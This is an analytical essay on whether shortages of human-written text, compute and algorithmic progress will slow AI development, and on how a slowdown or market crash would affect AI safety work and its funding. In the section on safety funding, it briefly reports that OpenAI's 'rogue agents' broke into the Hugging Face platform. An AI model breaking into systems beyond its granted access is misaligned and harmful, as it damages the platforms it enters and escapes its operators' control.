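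Villalobos and colleagues projected demand by averaging two forecasts. One extended the past growth of datasets, 2.4× a year, from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other applied the rule of 20 tokens per parameter to a forecast of training compute. Their median estimate is that demand will reach the stock of human-written text in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. A training run would then take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times as much as Grok 4. If developers overtrain by a factor of 5, demand will reach the stock a year earlier, in 2027. Because demand grows so fast, even a tenfold error in the estimated stock would shift the date by only a few years.

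The 2022 version predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It assumed that about half of a good dataset had to come from books, scientific papers and other curated sources, which limited the supply to about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work even better, which raised the estimate fivefold. The discovery that models can learn from repeated text raised it by another factor of two to five. Overall, the estimate rose about 30-fold in two years, although the web had hardly grown.

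Later assessments have kept the new dates. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that human-written text might run out before 2030 but that data as a whole will not. According to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, the AI Index Report 2026 still cites projected dates of 2026 to 2032.

### The largest datasets in 2026

*Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* (Tramel, 2026) lists the training data that developers have disclosed for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The table adds figures from three later releases: *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) and Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*.

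| Model | Date | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | About 40 trillion |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | 33.6 trillion |
| LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | More than 35 trillion |

The largest disclosed dataset more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, then stopped growing. If it had grown 2.4× a year, it would have reached about 110 trillion tokens by June 2026. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that figure is doubtful because it lists only 23 trillion for the smaller model OpenAI released with it.

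Fourteen months without growth is too short a period to confirm a plateau, and the leading closed labs keep their figures secret. Flat datasets also don't prove that developers are short of text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, so its main training took about 10^25 FLOP. Under the 20-token rule, that much compute requires only about 6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek could have used more text if it had been willing to pay for the extra compute.

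### Repetition, images and video

The simplest way to make the supply of text last longer is to train on it more than once. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Muennighoff and colleagues found that repetition could make up for having up to 75% less text.

Larger models may benefit less from repeated text. Microsoft AI trained two models on about 20 trillion tokens each, with different mixes of the same sources. One mix emphasised science and mathematics, and about half of the other was code. The science-heavy model was better at predicting scientific text early in training, but the code-heavy one overtook it midway. In smaller models, the science-heavy mix had stayed ahead. The researchers suspect the cause was two sources with many near-duplicates, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mix and 0.3% of the other, but they didn't test this explanation separately. If repetition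 is useless for the largest models, the stock of text would shrink from 300 trillion tokens to about 100 trillion and run out a little over a year earlier.

Images and video could add more training data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its videos to 1,350 trillion, counting 30 tokens for each image or second of video. In its 2024 study of limits to training, Epoch AI thought such data might triple the supply, while *AI in 2030* suggests it could increase the supply tenfold or more. If the amount of data used in training grows 2.4× a year, tripling the supply would delay the shortage by 1.3 years and a tenfold increase would delay it by 2.6.

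These conversions are a poor guide to how much a model learns from a video. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that training on text and images together improved performance on both. This is encouraging evidence that images can complement text, but it doesn't show that they can replace it.

Private messages and closed social media platforms hold perhaps another 2,000 trillion tokens. Using them would violate people's privacy, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that it would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. Paying people to write more is even less practical. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

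### Text written by models

AI models can generate enormous amounts of text. In early 2024 OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, which is more than any dataset in the table contains.

Much of the synthetic text in training data starts from human text. A developer might have a model rephrase web pages, turn them into questions and answers, or add the reasoning behind a solution. By Tramel's count, synthetic text made up 5.5 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens for Microsoft's Phi-4, and about 8 trillion of the 17 trillion for Arcee's Trinity Large. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), web and question-answering text is about a quarter of the pre-training data, measured by file size. Most of the rest is rewrites, worked solutions, reasoning and invented tasks.

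These figures measure how much synthetic text developers use, but not how much it helps. Microsoft AI used none to pre-train MAI-Thinking-1, which is nonetheless competitive with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of tests. So at today's scale, a developer can build a strong model without synthetic pre-training text.

The main objection to synthetic text is that models degrade when they learn from model output, which Shumailov and colleagues called model collapse in a 2024 paper. Rare material disappears first. Suppose that one word in 1,000 in a human text is "heron", and a model writes 1,000 words with the same frequencies. There is a 37% chance that "heron" doesn't appear. If it doesn't, a second model that learns only from this output will never use the word, and neither will its successors. Over many generations, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic.

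This happens when each model learns mainly from the unfiltered output of the one before. If the original human text stays in the training data, "heron" stays too. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing in human text or making the synthetic text more varied reduced the damage, though other studies found that repeated rounds brought diminishing or even negative returns. Developers also filter what they collect. DeepSeek removed mass-produced and templated web pages to lower the risk of collapse, and Microsoft AI tries to remove AI-written text from its sources. As more of the web becomes AI-written, finding new human text will get harder.

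### Tasks with answers that software can check

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks largely avoids this problem, because the check supplies information that the model lacks, such as whether plausible-looking code passes its tests. The model attempts a problem many times, a program tests each answer, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

Reasoning training can use a small amount of human-written data to produce far more generated data. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1 used tens of millions of human-written tokens, from which the model generated trillions, or very roughly 100,000 generated tokens for each human-written one.

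MAI-Thinking-1 was trained on no examples of such reasoning before its reinforcement learning began. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. During reinforcement learning, its performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training, so each equal gain required multiplying the training by roughly the same factor.

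Developers can generate the tasks as well as the answers. The training of *Kimi K2* (2025) included synthetic tasks for AI agents and practice in real and simulated environments. Training and evaluating its successor, Kimi K3, required 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual computers in which a model can safely run programs), according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

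### Has generated data replaced human text?

Reinforcement learning has started to substitute for additional human-written text, but only partly. AI capabilities have kept improving since disclosed datasets stopped growing, and reinforcement learning is a plausible reason. But too little time has passed to show that capabilities can keep improving without larger datasets, and the largest disclosed datasets contain only about a third as many tokens as the estimated stock of distinct, good text. Reinforcement learning also still starts from a model trained on trillions of tokens of human writing.

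Generated data is weakest for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, such as giving strategic advice, choosing a research question or writing a good essay. People can rate the answers, but this is slow and expensive. A second model can act as the judge, but it may reward answers that merely sound convincing, and the model being trained can then learn the judge's mistakes. Sometimes real-world outcomes show whether an answer was good, but only years later.

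A shortage of human text may never matter much if the skills that models learn from checkable tasks carry over to other work. If they don't, models could keep improving quickly at programming while their judgement improves slowly. Epoch AI is unsure how broad and lasting the benefits of synthetic data will be, partly because a model can generate only what its existing knowledge allows. Epoch AI expects specialist data to become more valuable, especially hard problems whose solutions are easy to verify.

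### How a data limit becomes a demand for compute

Collecting human text takes little compute, whereas a model has to compute every token it generates. Of the 6 operations per parameter that training takes for each token, about 2 go into the prediction and 4 into adjusting the model. Generating a token requires only the prediction. If a developer keeps one in every k attempts and trains a model of the same size on it, the compute per training token, relative to human text, is

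(2k + 6) / 6

| Attempts for each one kept | Compute per training token, relative to human text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3× |
| 10 | 4.3× |
| 100 | 34× |

The total computing power needed is higher, since checking answers and running sandboxes uses some too. Harder tasks also take more, and developers need them because a model learns little from problems it always solves. However, generation is easier than ordinary training to spread over several data centres, so it needs less electrical power in any one place.

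Developers could also keep the dataset fixed and make the model larger. Epoch AI calculates that with 300 trillion tokens, this could bring the same gains as increasing compute about 100-fold with ample data, after which progress would level off. If compute grows 5× a year, a 100-fold increase takes just under three years.

A developer who runs out of new text depends more on chips, electricity and money. If growth in compute also slowed, the supply of AI-generated data would grow more slowly. A forecast that treats the limits on data and compute as independent would therefore underestimate the risk of both slowing progress at once.

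## Can better algorithms replace growth in compute?

Better algorithms account for about half or more of recent growth in AI capabilities, according to the best available estimates, so models would probably keep improving for some time if compute stopped growing. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute, and some of the best methods help mainly in large training runs. A slowdown in compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too, unless AI systems learn to get much more out of each experiment.

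### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data and training techniques, as well as better algorithms, as gains in algorithmic efficiency. A lab that filters its training text more carefully therefore improves its algorithmic efficiency even if its code stays the same.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate of progress from 1,324 benchmark scores of 179 models. They first placed all the models on a single capability scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

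capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of its algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models that Meta trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Over three generations of Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

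The result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives 4× a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the full uncertainty range is 1×, which means no progress, to 50×. The choice of models matters too. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, estimated a rate ten times the central estimate. A commenter objected that the result came mainly from including models such as Grok 3, whose developers had reportedly used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models can easily match such a model with far less compute.

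Some of the measured gain also comes from compute that isn't counted. If a developer trains a model on text that a larger model wrote, the compute used to generate that text doesn't count as training compute, so the new model looks more efficient than it is. For this reason, Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be imitations of larger ones.

With their value of k, 5× annual growth in compute adds 0.27 units of capability a year and better algorithms add 0.30, so each would account for about half of recent progress.

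### Evidence from Anthropic

Kaplan, who can see Anthropic's internal data, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Part of the evidence is that most 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, many with far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

The models that advanced the frontier outperformed Grok 4 with less than a fifth of its training compute. That is consistent with efficiency improving several times over each year, although Grok 4 may be easy to beat for the same reason as Grok 3. The figure also excludes compute used for the experiments that led to each model's training run.

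Kaplan's claim is compatible with the estimate that algorithms account for about half of progress if Anthropic's training compute has grown more slowly than the industry's. Under the same formula, algorithms account for more than 70% of a lab's progress if its compute only doubles each year.

Reinforcement learning is the clearest recent example of a better method. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capability scale. That gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. It came largely from reinforcement learning, which also requires compute.

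Despite this evidence, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. An idea for a better method is of little use until someone tests it, and most ideas fail. If a lab's compute stops growing, the lab can't run more or larger tests without taking chips from other work.

### Can research effort replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the problem with a production function, a formula for how much output a combination of inputs yields. Algorithms improve at the rate

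dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, F is the total research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent φ determines whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Research effort combines research compute K with the work L of human or AI researchers:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

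The number γ sets the relative importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

The table shows how research effort changes when a lab gets more researchers but no more compute. Both inputs start at 1 and are equally important (γ = 0.5).

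| Researchers, relative to the start | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 2.00 |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute (σ) is 2, a thousand times as many researchers can make up for a lack of new chips. If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double the research effort, because they would be waiting for experiments to finish.

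This difference determines whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without limit on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, they could when φ + λ is greater than 1, but if σ is below 1, φ alone must be greater than 1. If φ were that high, a constant number of human researchers could cause the same acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline estimate is 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are good substitutes. But when they measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other at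 all.

The estimates conflict because the price of an operation fell while the size of an experiment grew. Operations became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs bought so many more that compute's share of their costs rose, which is typical of substitutes. But the cost of an experiment at close to the full size of a frontier model rose faster than wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as they would if experiments were indispensable.

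The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab could run never changes in their data. In a later paper, Whitfill and coauthors assume that final training takes a tenth of a lab's research and development (R&D) compute, which would make research compute nine times as large as training compute. Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong.

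The underlying disagreement is about whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If they can, clever researchers can save a lot of compute by testing ideas at small scale.

### Gains that depend on scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. It assumed that no method helps large models much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by removing innovations from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed.

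Most of the innovations saved less than half the compute. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains gives a factor of 21.7, but all the innovations together made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes. The advantage of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, over LSTMs grew from 7.9× at one level of performance to 29× at a higher level. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, they estimated the following gains:

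| Innovation | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between parameters and text | 3.7× |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

The first two gains grow with scale, and they make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount by today's standards, the total gain might be only 20×, less than the 32× that Gundlach and colleagues credit to Moore's law over ten years.

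Measured efficiency can therefore rise even if no one invents a better algorithm. If a developer trains ever larger transformers of the same design, their efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the advantage over LSTMs is greater at larger scales, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers. Some of the sixfold yearly gain found by Ho and colleagues could come from this effect, because they also assumed that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, which they lacked the data to test. That part of the gain would disappear if compute stopped growing.

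Discovering a method can also require large training runs. A lab without spare compute might reject an idea that looks useless in a small test but would have worked well in a frontier model.

The largest model in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had only 29 million parameters, so their figures for 2023 are extrapolated far beyond the scale they tested. They also left out innovations from after 2023 and did not test better data or reinforcement learning, two of the main sources of progress since then.

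### A forecast for a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI progress. They used METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, and started from two equations:

time horizon = f(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute and A is a multiplier for better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent β sets how much harder progress gets as algorithms improve, and λ sets the return on more experiments. The second equation has no term for researchers, human or AI. This treats experiments as the bottleneck and rules out by assumption the possibility that AI researchers could keep progress going on a fixed stock of chips.

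If experimental compute keeps growing steadily, the growth rate of algorithms settles at λ/β times the growth rate of that compute. Whitfill and colleagues also assumed that training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute. This gives

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is now the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so half of 4× a year is 2× a year. Both time horizons and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ was constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizons.

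OpenAI's compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, with time horizons doubling every seven months, or 3.3× a year. If spending stopped growing and compute rose only with chip performance per dollar, at 1.49× a year, time horizons would double about every 21 months, assuming they still grew at the same rate as compute.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizons within each family, or 95% after they corrected for models trained on too much or too little text. But returns seemed to level off slightly for the largest models. The same data imply that algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.9× to 37×.

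For the forecast itself, they used OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025, in which compute keeps to its trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly:

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, with falling returns | 7 years |

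Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining improvement would come after the slowdown had begun. The last row uses a version in which each increase in compute helps less than the one before, as seems to happen with the largest Llama and Qwen models. Adding human researchers makes less difference, since halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

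### METR's faster trend

Time horizons have since grown much faster than the old trend. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow 10× a year. Public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If this trend continues, models will reach tasks of one working month (167 hours) around September 2027. Even at the old rate of doubling every seven months, they would get there in mid-2028.

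Growth in compute explains part of the acceleration. Multiplying the growth in each lab's spending by the improvement in chips gives compute growth of roughly 6× a year for Anthropic and 4.5× for OpenAI. If time horizons still grew at the same rate as compute, they would double every 4.7 to 5.6 months. Something else must explain the rest of the acceleration, unless the new tasks or the labs' secrecy about research compute distort the comparison.

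Reinforcement learning is a likely source of the acceleration in AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in capabilities would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. Until then, labs can increase the compute they spend on reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute. METR's November figure shows no sign of that slowdown yet.

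This is evidence against the idea that compute growth alone determines the pace of progress. But it doesn't test the forecast of what happens when compute growth slows, because the labs' compute is still growing quickly.

### Compute spent on using models

Labs can also improve results by using more compute when a model runs. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or many agents can try different approaches to a task. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved results as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, though each answer costs much more.

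Epoch AI found that agent capacity grew 4.6× in a year while this kind of compute grew only 2.6×, so each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If that improvement continued after chip purchases stopped adding to total compute, agent capacity would still double about every 15 months.

The figures measure how much work agents can do, but not how well they do it. A thousand agents can search for software bugs in parallel, but they may all fail at a problem that is too hard for the underlying model. Longer reasoning also uses chips that are needed for training and experiments, so a shortage of compute would limit it too.

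### AI systems as researchers

AI systems could do more to overcome a compute limit if they took over the research itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and doesn't measure how much faster the work went. By Amdahl's law, if the other 74% took as long as before, the whole would be only 1.35 times as fast even if Claude finished its part instantly.

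METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a larger effect on speed. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3× to 3×. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Outsiders can't check these conclusions well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

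The economist's question is whether research sped up because of AI labour or because of the extra chips that arrived at the same time. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab with more productive researchers has a strong reason to buy more compute for them. Counting this compute separately lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

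labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

This is the in-between case, in which σ equals 1. Doubling both labour and compute doubles the speed of research, but doubling labour alone makes research only 1.46 times as fast. To double the speed without more compute, a lab would need 3.5 times as much labour.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that the twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims that compute limits research, but that compute could still become a limit later. Tadepalli's point weakens the first conclusion, since Anthropic's compute was growing throughout. Davidson also warns that progress could be much slower on a fixed stock of chips if the best algorithms depend on scale.

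In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured more directly how much good judgement can improve the results from a fixed amount of compute. They gave AI models and 24 experts eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resistant to malicious prompts. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI model wrote and ran all the code. Each had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU.

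The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best expert attempt on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It needed roughly 17 hours of computing to get as far as the expert did in 40, and each attempt cost about one thirtieth as much. The efficiency of frontier models had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

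Final scores, by contrast, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. Models have quickly become faster at reaching expert level, but they are not improving beyond it at the same pace. The saving in experiments is the more relevant measure of whether algorithms can replace compute, but only if it carries over to problems that no expert has solved.

The tasks also favour AI. Jaffe and Sherburn designed them to give quick feedback and easily verified results, and supplied the research problem instead of asking models to choose one. Forty hours on an H100 provides at most about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/700,000 of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP training run. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest gains appear only at large scale, skill at such small experiments may not be enough to find them.

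Researchers can also save compute by running experiments in a better order, but adding more researchers doesn't always make this possible. TasteVal's participants ran one experiment at a time and learned from each before designing the next. Epoch AI argues in a July 2026 report that even millions of AI researchers could run into this limit, because they would have to divide up the work, coordinate it and combine the results.

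## Would a slowdown or a crash leave more time for AI safety work?

A slowdown in AI inputs would probably leave more time for safety work. A crash would too, but it would also cut some of the funding for that work. A deliberate pause is harder to judge, because chips and untested methods can accumulate during it.

The extra time helps only if people use it to prepare for more capable systems. They need methods for making AI systems do what their developers intend (alignment), evaluations that reveal dangerous abilities, staff who can apply both, and institutions such as auditors and regulators that can act on the results. A lab can run an existing evaluation within days, but building an institution takes years.

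### When is powerful AI most likely to arrive?

In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, Benjamin Todd argues that the chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) is concentrated in the next few years. AGI here means a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. AI improves as developers add compute and research effort, and neither can keep growing at its current pace much beyond 2030. If nobody knows how much more progress AGI requires, it is most likely to arrive in the years when progress is fastest.

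Todd expects compute to grow more slowly after 2028, because AI chips already take up about half of TSMC's most advanced capacity. Once they take up all of it, the supply of lithography machines, which print the circuits, might limit growth in world chip production to 20% a year. If chips also improved 30% a year, compute would grow roughly 50% a year. Progress that used to take two years would take three to five, or five to seven if growth in the research workforce also slowed dramatically.

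Todd very roughly puts 40% on transformative AI within the next few years, 30% on a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% on everything else. These numbers can move by 25 percentage points "depending on the day". If the first 40% covers 2027 to 2029 and the next 30% covers 2030 to 2035, the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, is about 16% through 2029 and 11% after that.

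The table shows how likely a safety project is to finish before transformative AI arrives, as seen from the start of 2027. The first row assumes no slowdown, the second uses Todd's odds, and the third assumes a sharper slowdown.

| Yearly chance from 2030 | Three-year project begun in 2027 | Three-year project begun in 2030 | Nine-year project begun in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 60% | 36% | 22% |
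| 11% | 60% | 42% | 30% |
| 5% | 60% | 51% | 44% |

Starting the short project immediately is better in every case, but waiting until 2030 lowers its chance of finishing in time by 24 percentage points without a slowdown and by 9 with a sharp one. The nine-year project is twice as likely to finish in time if the slowdown is sharp. The argument therefore supports starting urgent work now, but not abandoning slow research or spending every dollar before 2030.

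Todd's odds imply a fairly mild slowdown. If two years of progress took three to five years, the yearly chance should fall from 16% to between 6% and 10%. If it took five to seven years, the chance should fall to about 5% or 6%. Todd may give higher odds than these because he expects progress to slow gradually, and thinks AI that is already close by 2029 would probably still get there in the early 2030s.

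The argument is weaker if AI still needs a new idea. Today's models learn poorly from small amounts of data and struggle with long, ill-defined projects. If more compute doesn't fix these problems, the yearly chance depends less on how fast inputs grow. New sources of progress have also appeared every year or two, as reinforcement learning did in 2024. If AI systems take over AI research before the inputs slow down, the slowdown may come too late to leave more time for safety work.

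### Would safety research slow down as well?

Slower growth in compute could delay advanced AI by several years, but safety researchers use compute too. Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety, encourages its grantees to consider larger compute budgets (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026).

Safety researchers outside the labs are limited mainly by their budgets and the price of chips. They use so little compute that the world's total supply hardly limits them. In October 2026 Nvidia committed computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, about 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure. Safety teams inside labs have access to far more hardware, but they compete for it with product teams and capabilities researchers.

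If frontier models stopped getting bigger, safety researchers could also do more with the same number of chips, because testing a larger model takes more compute and harder tasks take longer to run. According to 80,000 Hours, METR can't make new tasks fast enough to measure the best models. A plateau could give evaluators time to catch up.

A plateau would probably slow AI capabilities more than it slowed preparation for them. The models that assist safety researchers would improve more slowly, but recruiting staff, drafting laws and setting up audits depend much less on compute.

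### Safety funding in a crash

Philanthropic funding for AI safety roughly tripled in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose figures add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some count the same money twice. These are some of the largest:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of money |
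|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Donors it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz |

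Coefficient Giving reports a lower figure of $351 million for its technical safety, security and fieldbuilding work in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. Either way, the field depends heavily on one couple, Moskovitz and Tuna. In its recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving says it expects about $1 billion of its AI grants in 2026 to come from Good Ventures, the couple's own foundation.

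The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI companies' share prices. The nonprofit, Redwood Research, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. If AI shares fell, the budget for such investigations could shrink when they were most needed.

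So far, this applies more to expected funding than to existing funding. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune has paid for most of the $7 billion Coefficient Giving has given away. Any of that fortune still in Meta shares would lose value in an AI bust, though Meta also has a large advertising business. The OpenAI Foundation is much more exposed. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, so its income depends less on AI shares, but a bust could still reduce it if its donors own some.

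Coefficient Giving also invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep its policy work independent of any financial interest in those companies, so a crash in the shares would leave the foundation with less money.

The expected money comes from the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% a year would provide $37 billion annually, or about $15.5 billion if the shares lost 58% of their value, the median fall in Warren and Gildea's busts. Even the smaller sum is eight times this year's safety funding, although most of it would presumably go to other causes. A cancelled listing could do more harm than a fall in price,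 because employees would find it much harder to turn their shares into donations.

Multi-year grants offer some protection. Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three. But a collapse lasts at least three years by the cut-off used for other inputs, so Redwood would need new money before the collapse ended.

Safety funding could fall by half from its 2026 total and still be about 60% higher than in 2025. Money would also buy more in a bust if laid-off engineers accepted lower salaries and chip rents fell. The field is short of people as well as money. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main thing holding it back, and its chief executive told Smith that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

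Safety teams inside labs might fare worse, because they depend on their employers' revenue and investors. A lab running out of cash has reason to protect work that customers pay for, so it would probably keep the monitoring it needs to sell its products and cut research with no immediate use.

A crash could either reduce or increase the competitive pressure on labs. If fewer labs survived, they could agree on safety measures more easily, but a lab struggling to survive might skip tests to release a model sooner. Cheap chips would help less careful developers as much as safety researchers. Capabilities research would also continue, as neural network research did through the AI winters.

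### Slowing down on purpose

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. It says competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to.

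The four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). That month, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so prevention could keep up. A few days later, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the wider industry was divided over a coordinated slowdown.

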